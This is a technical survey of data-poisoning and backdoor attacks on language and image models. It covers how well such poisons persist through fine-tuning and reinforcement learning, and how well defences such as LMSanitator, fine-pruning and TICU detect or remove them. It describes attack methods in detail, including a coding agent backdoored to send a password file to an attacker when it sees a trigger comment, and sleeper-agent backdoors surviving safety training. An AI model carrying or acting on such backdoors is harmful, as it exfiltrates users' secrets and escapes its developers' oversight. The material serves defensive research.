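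The dose series allows a rough comparison with denial of service. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model with a rare trigger produced the command on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the data was poison, 0.8% when 0.01% was, and 1.4% when 0.0005% was. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the last two probably differ by chance. Denial of service was still nearly as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%, in models of similar size that also trained on 100 billion tokens. This suggests that the less specific attack persists at lower doses, but an exact command is also harder to learn than gibberish, and the two studies used different post-training and different measures.

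### The largest test

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the largest test of persistence through both SFT and reinforcement learning among models whose size is public. It used programming agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger, a comment in a piece of code, made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. Unlike in the pre-training studies, the attacker controlled the released weights.

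The developer then trained each model on clean examples of programming work, with 3,000 SFT updates followed by 150 steps of GRPO. The table gives the success rate on 100 triggered inputs, with one attempt each.

| Model | On release | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible place, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, but with 100 inputs that is a difference of six responses, which could easily be chance.

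When the attacker prepared the backdoor for the developer's training before release, the rate rose to 74% after SFT and 76% after GRPO in the 7-billion-parameter model, and to 37% and 36% in the largest model. The goal and the trigger stayed the same, so the attacker's preparation accounts for the difference.

However, the result for the largest model is limited as evidence because the attack left the model much worse at coding. It solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, before the attack, 6.7% with the unprepared backdoor, and 4.7% after all the clean training. A developer who compared it with the original would notice at once that something was wrong. GRPO also failed to improve its performance, so the test provides little evidence about whether a backdoor would survive reinforcement learning that substantially changed the model's abilities.

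The largest model used to test whether gibberish-producing poison persists still seems to be the 7-billion-parameter model of Yiming Zhang and colleagues. It went through SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues implanted the same kind of poison in a model almost twice as large, but didn't post-train it.

### When preference training removed the poison

Sanderson and colleagues found much less persistence than the agent studies did. They poisoned SFT data so that models would comply with harmful requests containing a certain phrase. When they poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after SFT. Clean PPO then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Clean DPO did the same in separate experiments with a lower poisoning rate of 0.5%.

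The content of the later training probably explains some of the contrast with Zhan and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues used preference data about harmful requests. These requests closely resembled the triggered prompts but lacked the added phrase, so the new training discouraged something close to the poisoned behaviour. In the programming study, GRPO rewarded the model for fixing bugs, and the training data didn't cover when to leave passwords alone. Reinforcement learning for safety doesn't always remove a poison, though. As Zhan and colleagues recount, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors causing models to insert vulnerabilities into code stayed active through PPO safety training.

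Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence comes from attacks on both stages. Poisoning 5% of the preference data for PPO had little effect by itself, but it brought the backdoor back when the SFT data had also been poisoned. However, these models went straight from poisoned SFT to poisoned PPO, with no clean preference training in between. The experiment therefore shows that the two sets of poisoned data reinforce each other, but not that the backdoor remains in a model after clean training has reduced its success rate to zero. Testing that would mean adding the small amount of poisoned preference data after clean training, then comparing the result with the effect of the same data on a model that had never been poisoned.

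## Can a poison with no trigger lower accuracy on every later task?

A poison with no trigger has to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which are the inputs the victim fine-tunes on. In image recognition, one such poison lowered accuracy on every later task tested, but the experiments altered every pre-training image and kept the encoder frozen afterwards. Very few experiments fine-tune a whole poisoned model on clean data and compare it with an unpoisoned one.

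### Damage that the victim trains against

Fine-tuning on clean data gives a model no direct reason to lose a backdoor, but it does train against damage to ordinary inputs. Suppose the attacker simply wants the loss on the victim's ordinary messages, L_FT, to be as high as possible. The attacker's own loss is then L_P = −L_FT, and the first-order formula for one step of fine-tuning becomes

L_P(θ′) − L_P(θ) ≈ η‖∇L_FT(θ)‖²

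The right-hand side is positive as long as the gradient of the victim's loss is nonzero, so every small step repairs some of the damage.

The damage could still outlast fine-tuning if the victim has too little data to repair the model fully. The company with the spam filter would be in this position if a poison had stopped its model from learning English. The lasting damage is the gap in accuracy between the poisoned model and a clean one after the same fine-tuning. A victim who tries a second model will notice a large gap and switch to it, but one with nothing to compare against may conclude that the task is hard.

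The formula also assumes that the victim trains the model on the ability the poison damaged. Fine-tuning on spam, for example, does not directly train a model to recover its arithmetic.

### Poisoning the later task's data

Lu and colleagues instead poisoned the later task's data and kept the encoder clean and frozen. They use "fine-tuning" to mean training a head on the dataset the encoder learned from, and "transfer learning" to mean training a head on a new dataset.

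Their most effective attack, gradient cancelling, starts by choosing a bad head. The attacker takes the weights of a well-trained head and corrupts them until accuracy is poor, which gives target weights ω̂. The attacker then looks for poisoned images ν whose gradient cancels that of the clean images μ:

∇ℓ(f(μ); ω̂) + ∇ℓ(f(ν); ω̂) = 0

Here f is the frozen encoder and ℓ is the head's loss. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the victim's head can end up at ω̂. A linear head trained on a frozen encoder with the usual cross-entropy loss has no bad local minima, so a point with zero gradient minimizes the loss on the poisoned data.

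When Lu and colleagues put no limits on the images, the attack nearly reached its target with 1,500 poisoned images, equal to 3% of the clean training set. But the pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal on the same dataset and 290 times larger on the new one, and the pictures looked like noise. Most of the effect disappeared when they confined the pixel values to the normal range and penalised any departure from a real picture.

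To recover some of it, they split the problem into three stages:

1. Choose the bad head ω̂, as before.
2. Find poisoned representations ζ that cancel the gradient, without worrying about which images could produce them.
3. Find images that the encoder maps close to ζ and that still resemble real pictures μ′, by minimising (γ/2)‖f(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖μ′ − ν‖².

A larger β keeps the images closer to real ones. The table gives the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, with a 3% budget.

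| Attack | Same dataset (clean accuracy 89.71%) | New dataset (clean accuracy 93.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient cancelling, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Poisoned representations alone (stage 2) | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Three-stage attack, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| The same, without out-of-range images | none to remove | 7.21 |

The third row isn't a practical attack, since nobody can insert representations into a dataset of pictures. It does show that bad representations are easy to find and that the difficulty is finding plausible images that produce them. The 21.53 is misleading because about 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values, and removing those images eliminated two thirds of the damage.

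The unlimited attack also depends on the encoder it was made for. *SaTML Rebuttal*, a published set of replies to reviewers, reports that images made for one network lowered accuracy by 29.54 points on that network but by only 6.23 points on a larger one.

One of their results contrasts with BadPre, whose triggered accuracy on two-label tasks was mostly close to chance. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled as tumour or no tumour, 150 unlimited poisoned images lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 30.07%. If the labels are equally common, guessing would score 50%, so the head did worse than chance, and reversing its answers would have given about 70% accuracy. The poison left the information in the representation intact but caused the head to misuse it.

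For the same reason, this kind of poison should not persist. The encoder never changed, so a victim who discards the head and trains a new one on clean labels gets the original accuracy back.

### Unlearnable examples

Some owners of images want to publish them without letting others train on them. They can add faint noise that makes the pictures useless as training data, and researchers call the result unlearnable examples. Lu and colleagues tested a version that chooses the noise δ by solving

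min over ω, min over δ of ℓ(f(μ + δ); ω)

Both steps reduce the loss, but they harm the model because the noise predicts the label so well that the model can fit the labels while learning little else. It then classifies real images without the noise poorly. The attacker here alters every training image, in contrast to the 3% budget above.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with clean and with altered training data. The top row comes from the original work on this method, so its set-up may also differ from that of the other rows.

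| What the victim trains | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |
| Whole network, from clean pre-trained weights | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |

Pre-training gives considerable protection against poison in the later data, and freezing the encoder gives more because that data can't change its weights. Freezing also preserves any poison already in the weights, as happens with LoRA and learned prompts.

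*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) suggests that, in the frozen case, the early layers of a pre-trained network protect it because they respond mainly to the broad, smooth patterns of natural images and filter out the finer patterns that make up most of the added noise. This protection may not last, because attackers can design the noise with pre-training in mind. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) optimises its noise against pre-trained networks that the victim then trains in full.

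*Train in Vain* (2026) presents a comparable attack on programming data, altering code so that it still works but teaches a model little. When only 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, StarCoderBase, an open code model, performed about as well as it had before fine-tuning. When DeepSeek-6.7B, another code model, was fine-tuned with LoRA, its performance also fell back towards that of the base model. The poison mainly cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning, which is a weaker effect than damaging what the model already knew.

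### Poisoning the images an encoder learns from

An attacker has to damage the encoder to affect every later task. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) does this by altering pre-training images. Contrastive learning uses no labels. It makes two different versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the encoder to give versions of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones.

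The attack again uses noise that makes the training task too easy:

min over θ, δ of L_CL(f_θ; x + δ(x))

L_CL is the contrastive loss, and δ may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The encoder learns to match the two copies of an image by their noise, without learning what the picture contains. He and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the distance between the two copies' representations. The distance was always close to zero for poisoned images but could be as large as 1 for clean ones.

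This poison is fully untargeted because it has no trigger, preferred label or fixed vector, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the later task. He et al. trained encoders with SimCLR, a popular contrastive method, then froze them and trained a linear head for each task. When the later task used a different image dataset, that dataset was clean.

| Encoder's training images | Later task | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
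|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 78.2% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | STL-10 | 82.0% | 67.8% |

Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 90.4%, so the pattern of the noise matters. The poisoned encoders still captured something about the images, since they scored above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

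All of these encoders were trained on data in which every image was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, He et al. also tested poisoning smaller shares of the images and, as a control, trained encoders on only the remaining clean images.

| Share of images poisoned | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

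With half the images poisoned, the noise lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than deleting those images would have. With 20% poisoned, it did no more harm than deletion. An outsider who slips pictures into a web-scale collection therefore has little to gain from this attack. It suits someone who owns the whole dataset. He and colleagues have such owners in mind, for example a hospital that shares its scans but doesn't want others to extract sensitive information from them.

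The attacker also benefits from knowing the training method. Noise designed against SimCLR lowered accuracy to 44.9% when the model was trained with SimCLR, but only to 82.0% and 85.4% with two other contrastive methods, MoCo and BYOL. Giving all images of a class the same noise transferred better, but it requires labels. When the attacker designed this noise with BYOL, accuracy was about 60% under all three methods.

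These results show that a damaged representation hurts many tasks, but because the encoder stayed frozen, they do not show whether fine-tuning would repair it. The closest evidence on repair comes from a targeted attack. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) reports that further training the encoder on clean pre-training data made the attack less successful, but collecting a large enough clean dataset took substantial manual work. The image literature seems to have no experiments that poison an encoder's pre-training data without a trigger and then fine-tune the whole network on a clean task.

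### Damage to language models before fine-tuning

An attacker also needs far more poison to damage a language model generally than to plant a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues report that their gibberish backdoor worked with much less than 0.1% of the training data poisoned, but that their poisoned models did not differ significantly from clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

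Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how general quality declines as the dose grows. They trained clean and poisoned language models in the same way, using larger doses than backdoor studies do, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training.

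This is surprising because a smooth model would give a = 2. If the clean model is at the minimum of its loss, a small dose moves the parameters in proportion to ε. The loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that movement. Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the damage a hundredfold.

Halder and colleagues propose that rare, extreme examples break this smoothness. For a simple regression model, they calculate the exact exponent relating damage to the amount of poison. It depends on q, a number that describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows as fast as the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3 these are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage about 4 times in the first case and 21 times in the second. If large language models resemble the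 first case, small doses do more harm than the smooth account suggests. But perplexity after pre-training doesn't measure how much of the harm would remain after fine-tuning.

Toxic training text doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on later tasks. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes language models whose pre-training data was up to 25% toxic posts from the forum 4chan. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

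### Damage that remained after instruction tuning

The closest thing to a test of persistence is a study with no attacker, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025). Xing, Hong and colleagues continued the pre-training of four finished assistants on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts. The "junk" posts were short and popular, while the control posts were long and had no likes or replies. They then instruction-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

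| Test | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Science questions, answer only | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Tracking variables through a long text | 98.3 | 86.3 | 22.4 |

The control posts also did some harm, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Accuracy on science questions with written reasoning was 14.9 points lower with junk than with control posts. With 20% junk in the mixture, the loss was under one point, which again suggests that general damage requires a large dose.

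More instruction tuning and more clean pre-training both helped, but neither restored the original performance. Xing and colleagues infer that the junk had changed the models' representations. Part of the damage may be that the models learned to write briefly, since the junk posts were all under 30 tokens and the models' main fault was skipping reasoning steps. The loss was much smaller when the models only had to give an answer. Brevity less obviously explains the failures on long texts.

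These results are consistent with the gradient argument, because fine-tuning on general instructions gives a model little practice at tracking variables through a long document. Fine-tuning on that task would be a harder test.

Repair may also be easier in larger models. Graf and colleagues added text favouring one entity over another to pre-training data, with no trigger, and measured the bias before and after supervised fine-tuning. The poison is targeted, but like a general loss of accuracy, it affects ordinary inputs. In a model with 65 million parameters and 0.1% poison, the bias fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points, so about 40% of it remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained, even though the initial bias was about as strong as in the small model.

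## Which defences find or remove untargeted poisons?

LMSanitator, a defence that Wei and colleagues designed for task-blind poisons, caught about 92% of the poisoned models in their own tests. Fine-pruning, an older method, removed most of NeuBA's effect from BERT but worked less well on an image model. Many other defences look for one label that the attacker favours, which an untargeted poison may not have.

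### A label that is too easy to reach

Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, measures the smallest change that moves every input from one class into another. In a model with a targeted poison, adding the trigger is a small change that sends any input to the attacker's class. If one class is much easier to reach than the others, the model is probably poisoned.

Suppose a mail filter has five folders. The invented numbers below give, for each folder, the size of the smallest change that would send every message there.

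| Poison | Personal | Spam | Newsletters | Receipts | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Targeted at "personal" | 2 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Untargeted, errors spread over all folders | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Several triggers, together reaching every folder | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only a targeted poison makes one folder stand out. An attack like CUBA spreads its errors across folders instead of sending all messages to one, so the numbers look like those of a clean filter. If the triggers of POR or NeuBA together reach every folder, then every folder is easy to reach and none is an outlier.

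Fendley and colleagues conclude, citing BadPre, that Neural Cleanse isn't effective against untargeted attacks. They add that attacks on internal representations, such as NeuBA, can still do damage because Neural Cleanse examines only labels.

### Trying again after fine-tuning

Some poisons show their effect only after fine-tuning, so checking the released model alone isn't enough. Neural Cleanse can't run on a released encoder, which has no labels yet. But after the victim fine-tunes the model, an untargeted poison may give almost every triggered input the same label, as BadPre seems to have done on MRPC. Neural Cleanse is designed to detect this pattern, so in principle it could work at this stage.

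A defence that looks for an unusually easy label to reach would need enough labels to compare. A plain spam filter has only two, and one will usually be somewhat easier to reach than the other, with no third label to show whether the difference is unusual. The triggers would also have to favour the same label. POR-2's triggers usually reached every topic in the news task, which would leave no outlier.

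Finding the trigger is also hard in text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually. Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO, a method that gets around this by searching over the probability that each word belongs to the trigger. They poisoned 12 language models with POR, trained a news-topic classification head on each, and ran PICCOLO five times for each of the four topics. Only 8 of the 240 searches converged, and none found a real trigger. The words they found fooled the classifier for reasons unrelated to the poison.

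This test used POR, so a search might do better on BadPre. Wei and colleagues also left out one step of PICCOLO because that step assumes the poison is in the classification head. Still, the result suggests that a constant label wouldn't be enough for this kind of search to work on text.

### Deleting odd words

ONION cleans the input instead of examining the model. It removes words that make a text less fluent, such as the stray "zv" in "your parcel zv arrives on Monday". It doesn't use the label, so it works the same way whether or not the poison is targeted.

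Wei and colleagues tested a simplified version that deletes every word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it reduced POR's success rate against RoBERTa from 99.0% to 36.1%. On restaurant reviews with a larger RoBERTa, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 66.3%. Accuracy on clean text dropped by an average of 2.2 points across four cases, probably because the method also deletes useful words.

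ONION can help only when a trigger makes text less fluent, and nearly all the attacks Fendley and colleagues reviewed still worked against it.

### Searching for the representation

LMSanitator looks for the abnormal representation that a trigger produces, rather than for a trigger word or a favoured label. This representation exists before anyone adds a head to the model. Wei and colleagues based the method on two observations about models poisoned with POR. A trigger moves a text's representation much further than other words do, and different texts containing the same trigger have almost the same representation.

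The defender needs only some clean sentences, 2,000 in the experiments. LMSanitator inserts a few trainable vectors among the word embeddings of each sentence and keeps the model itself frozen. It then adjusts the inserted vectors to minimise

L = λ_D L_D + λ_div L_div + λ_P L_P

L_D is −MSE(F, F′), where F is the representation with the inserted vectors and F′ is the representation without them. Minimising it pushes F as far as possible from F′. L_div is low when all the sentences in a batch have similar representations, and L_P makes the search less likely to find the same representation twice. The λs are weights.

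The inserted vectors don't have to match real words, so LMSanitator can adjust them with ordinary gradient descent and avoid PICCOLO's difficulty. It discards a result if the inserted vectors lie outside the range of real embeddings or if the sentences still have varied representations. If any result remains after 30 rounds, it classifies the model as poisoned.

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 960 BERT and RoBERTa models. It classified 92.8% correctly, wrongly flagging 29 of the 480 clean models and missing 40 of the 480 poisoned ones.

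| Attack | Poisoned models missed |
|---|---|
| BToP | 1 of 120 |
| POR | 2 of 120 |
| NeuBA | 18 of 120 |
| POR for labelling individual tokens | 19 of 120 |

The large version of RoBERTa accounted for 27 of the 40 misses. Wei and colleagues think the search has more trouble converging in larger models and recommend more rounds for them.

The test may slightly overstate how well the method works. Wei and colleagues discarded poisoned models whose training hadn't fully converged, so the test left out weaker poisons. Their clean models were also fine-tuned versions of the public ones, whereas a company would normally want to check a model before fine-tuning it.

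False alarms would be a bigger problem in a public repository, where most models are presumably clean. If one model in 100 were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, about 87% of the flagged models would be clean. A false alarm hardly matters to a company choosing a single model, because it can pick another one.

Wei and colleagues also tested LMSanitator on models they hadn't poisoned themselves, the BERT and RoBERTa models that NeuBA's developers released. Each model had six triggers, and a longer search found 11 of the attacker's 12 vectors.

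### Using a model known to be poisoned

A company can also keep the poisoned model and use LMSanitator to monitor its inputs. For each input, LMSanitator compares the signs of the numbers in the representation with those in each abnormal vector it has found. If at least about 80% match, it treats the input as triggered. Random signs would match half the time. In most of the experiments, clean inputs matched on less than 70% of the signs and triggered ones on more than 90%.

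LMSanitator then deletes one word at a time, or a few neighbouring words, until the representation looks normal, and the model classifies the remaining text. This often restores the right answer. Rejecting triggered messages instead would let an attacker block mail by adding a trigger to it.

Wei and colleagues tested the monitor on their 72 combinations of attack, model and task with learned prompts. The table shows how many combinations were left at each attack success rate.

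| Attack | Below 1% | 1% to 5% | 5% to 15% | Above 15% | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 26.7% |
| POR | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 23.6% |
| NeuBA | 3 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 37.1% |

These rates apply to a defender who knows all of the attacker's vectors, because Wei and colleagues added by hand any that the search had missed. In a separate test on 42 poisoned models, the search found 239 of 252 vectors, so adding the missed ones would often make little difference. However, an attacker who can try every trigger needs only one that the monitor doesn't detect.

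Some of NeuBA's success rates after a defence make the attack look more effective than it was. In the RTE case where the attack had already failed without a defence, the rate was 9.7% with one. The 37.1% on restaurant reviews is more worrying, because the attack's success rate there was 81.0% before the defence.

The monitor relies on the model's weights staying frozen, as they do in prompt-tuning. Fine-tuning could move the triggered representation away from the vectors found in the released model. A company that wants to fine-tune could keep an untouched copy of the released model and pass each message through both models. Wei and colleagues describe such a two-pass check as effective but slow, and chose the faster version because prompt-tuning makes it possible.

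### Poisons that don't share a vector

LMSanitator suits POR and NeuBA because these attacks are untargeted only in the sense that they don't aim for a particular label. Each trigger still produces a single vector, which LMSanitator can find. A poison that pushed representations in many directions would leave no such vector. Wei and colleagues tested this by modifying POR attacks so that texts containing the same trigger had more varied representations. They describe this as moving from a targeted attack towards an untargeted one.

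Detection became harder as the representations spread out, but the attack also became weaker. The table gives results for a news-topic task. The last column is the share of inputs for which a trigger produced its associated label.

| Models detected | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Success with the associated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% | 78% | 38% |
| 3% | 88% | 41% | 18% |

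The untargeted rate fell more slowly than the targeted one. In the middle row, the attack still caused errors on 78% of inputs but was half as likely to be found. When detection failed almost completely, the attack had also lost most of its effect. These results cover one modification of POR, and a different poison might not face the same trade-off.

These tests didn't include BadPre. LMSanitator might find it if its triggered texts have nearly the same representation, as the MRPC results suggest. On STS-B, the poisoned model could still predict similarity to some extent, so the representations of triggered texts probably varied more, which could make the search harder.

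### Resetting and pruning the model

A defender can also try to remove the poison from the weights. Re-initialisation replaces the weights in some layers with random values and relies on fine-tuning to teach those layers the task. Pruning removes selected neurons. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. It relies on the assumption that the poison uses neurons the model doesn't need for ordinary text. A defender can use any of these methods without knowing the attacker's label.

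Zhang and colleagues tried re-initialisation, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation on NeuBA. Neural attention distillation was later used against CUBA and BadBone. In the table, the two percentages are the attack success rates for the task's two labels, and the number in brackets is clean performance (macro F1 for toxicity and spam, accuracy for the others).

| Model and task | No defence | Re-initialisation | Attention distillation | Fine-pruning |
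|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 100.0%, 93.0% (93.2) | 58.0%, 7.2% (93.2) | 100.0%, 99.7% (93.5) | 8.7%, 12.5% (92.0) |
| BERT, toxicity | 99.9%, 91.9% (80.7) | 26.6%, 75.9% (80.2) | 10.7%, 62.6% (80.8) | 9.3%, 44.6% (80.0) |
| BERT, spam | 99.2%, 92.5% (98.7) | 26.7%, 1.9% (98.8) | 100.0%, 98.6% (98.7) | 2.1%, 2.0% (98.6) |
| VGGNet, waste | 100.0%, 100.0% (92.6) | 100.0%, 100.0% (92.6) | 100.0%, 100.0% (91.8) | 82.1%, 11.0% (91.8) |
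| VGGNet, cats and dogs | 100.0%, 100.0% (96.1) | 100.0%, 100.0% (95.1) | 100.0%, 100.0% (95.8) | 8.5%, 24.2% (91.0) |
| VGGNet, traffic signs | 100.0%, 100.0% (99.9) | 100.0%, 97.8% (99.9) | 80.0%, 100.0% (99.8) | 0.6%, 42.0% (99.7) |

Fine-pruning was the most effective defence overall. It reduced clean performance by at most 1.2 points with BERT, and by 5.1 points with VGGNet on cats and dogs. With VGGNet, one trigger still made the model label 82.1% of organic waste as recyclable after fine-pruning.

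Much of the 44.6% that remained on toxicity detection after fine-pruning may be ordinary weakness in the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that searches a clean model for words that will fool its fine-tuned version, and it reached 30.4% for the same label.

How well re-initialisation works depends on which layer the defender resets. It helped with BERT, where resetting the small layer before the head worked best of three options. Resetting VGGNet's last layer did almost nothing. Fendley and colleagues point out that a poison in earlier layers can survive when the defender resets only later ones. Resetting earlier layers as well might remove it, but would also destroy more of the pre-training that the victim downloaded the model for.

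A real defender would probably get worse results than these. Zhang and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 60% of BERT's neurons and chose the percentage that gave the best resistance to NeuBA without hurting clean performance. They chose which layer to reset in a similar way. Both choices required measuring how well the attack worked, which a defender who doesn't know the triggers can't do.

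### Mixing in clean weights

Fine-mixing combines the weights of a suspect model with those of a clean pre-trained one, then fine-tunes the result. The clean weights weaken the poison, and fine-tuning restores performance on the task. In a review by Fendley and colleagues, all four papers that tested fine-pruning or fine-mixing found the method they tested effective. Two of the four concern code generation, for which few other defences exist.

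NeuBA is the only one of the four attacks that the review also lists as untargeted, and its developers tested only fine-pruning. So these papers offer some support for fine-pruning against an untargeted poison, with the exceptions in the table, but none for fine-mixing.

Fine-mixing also requires a trusted model with matching weights. A company that just wants BERT for its spam filter could use the trusted copy and discard the suspect one. Mixing makes more sense when the suspect model has had extra training that would be expensive to repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers digitally sign their models to make trusted copies easier to identify. Users could then check that nobody has altered the weights since the publisher signed them.

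### Reconstructing what the trigger does

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to estimate how a trigger changes an image's representation without having the trigger. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s_k that moves every clean image into that class when added to its representation. If h_i is the representation of image i and w_k holds the head's weights for class k, s_k must satisfy

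(w_k − w_j)·(h_i + s_k) ≥ 0

for every image i and every other class j. They then standardise the lengths of these vectors:

z_k = (‖s_k‖ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean length and σ the standard deviation. An unusually low z_k marks class k as the attacker's. This is Neural Cleanse's assumption again, applied to the representation instead of the input.

To remove the poison, the defender fine-tunes the model so that it still gives image i its correct label when the attacker's vector is added to h_i. This requires clean images equal to 5% of the training set. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. On traffic signs, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 2.4%.

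Iwahana and colleagues describe their results as consistently superior, but their averages don't fully support this. An earlier method, FT-SAM, left a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy than their method on CIFAR-10, and another, SAU, left an average attack success rate of only 0.09% on traffic signs.

All six attacks targeted a single class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave the case of several poisoned classes to future work. Another reason the method would probably struggle with POR and NeuBA is that it relies on poisoning having pulled the boundary of the attacker's class towards the clean images. With a task-blind poison, the victim trains the head on clean data, so there is no obvious reason for the boundary to have moved.

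It also can't identify a poisoned class when there are only two. If the shorter vector has length a and the longer has length b, then μ = (a + b)/2 and σ = (b − a)/2, so the standardised lengths are always −1 and 1. With C classes, z_k can't fall below −√(C − 1). The threshold of −2 that Iwahana and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 could therefore never flag a class in a task with five or fewer classes, which includes most of the text tasks used to test untargeted poisons.

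Their newer experiments also tested fine-pruning. In 6 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset with ResNet-18, the attack's success rate was above 97% after fine-pruning. These attacks were targeted, but the results suggest that fine-pruning is less effective than the review's four favourable papers imply.

### Unlearning a trigger without moving it

Gradient ascent, a common way to remove a known poison, trains the model to make the attacker's label less likely on triggered inputs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why the model may then just give those inputs another wrong label.

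Suppose the three-folder mail filter gives a triggered spam message these probabilities: 0.90 for "personal" (the attacker's choice), 0.08 for "newsletters" and 0.02 for "spam" (the correct label). If gradient ascent acted directly on the scores behind these probabilities with step size η, it would change them by

−0.10η, +0.08η and +0.02η

The score for "newsletters" rises four times as fast as the score for "spam". After enough steps, the message may end up in "newsletters". The targeted success rate would then be zero, but the untargeted rate wouldn't have improved.

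The proposed alternative, called TICU, trains the model to ignore the trigger. It pairs each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and minimises

L = L_clean + λ_pred L_pred + λ_rep L_rep + λ_reg L_reg

L_clean is the ordinary task loss. L_pred penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two copies, and L_rep penalises differences between their representations. L_reg keeps the weights close to their starting values. Since the loss does not depend on the attacker's label, it could in principle work against an untargeted poison.

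Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU only on targeted text poisons, but they also measured accuracy on test texts that all contained a trigger, which is one minus the untargeted success rate. On this measure, TICU came closer than the best competing method to a model retrained without poison in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

In one of its best results, on film reviews with Llama 2 and a sentence-structure trigger, TICU reached 79.4%, against 79.0% for the retrained model and 66.9% for the best competitor. On news topics with Mistral 7B and the same kind of trigger, it reached only 46.8%, against 78.5% for the retrained model.

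TICU needs an approximate trigger, which is the main obstacle to using it on a downloaded model. Chapagain and colleagues estimated the trigger by looking for clusters of suspicious examples in the poisoned training data. A company that downloads a model poisoned with POR never sees that data, and its own fine-tuning data is clean. LMSanitator's inserted vectors might work in place of the trigger, since they produce the same representation, but Chapagain and colleagues didn't test this.
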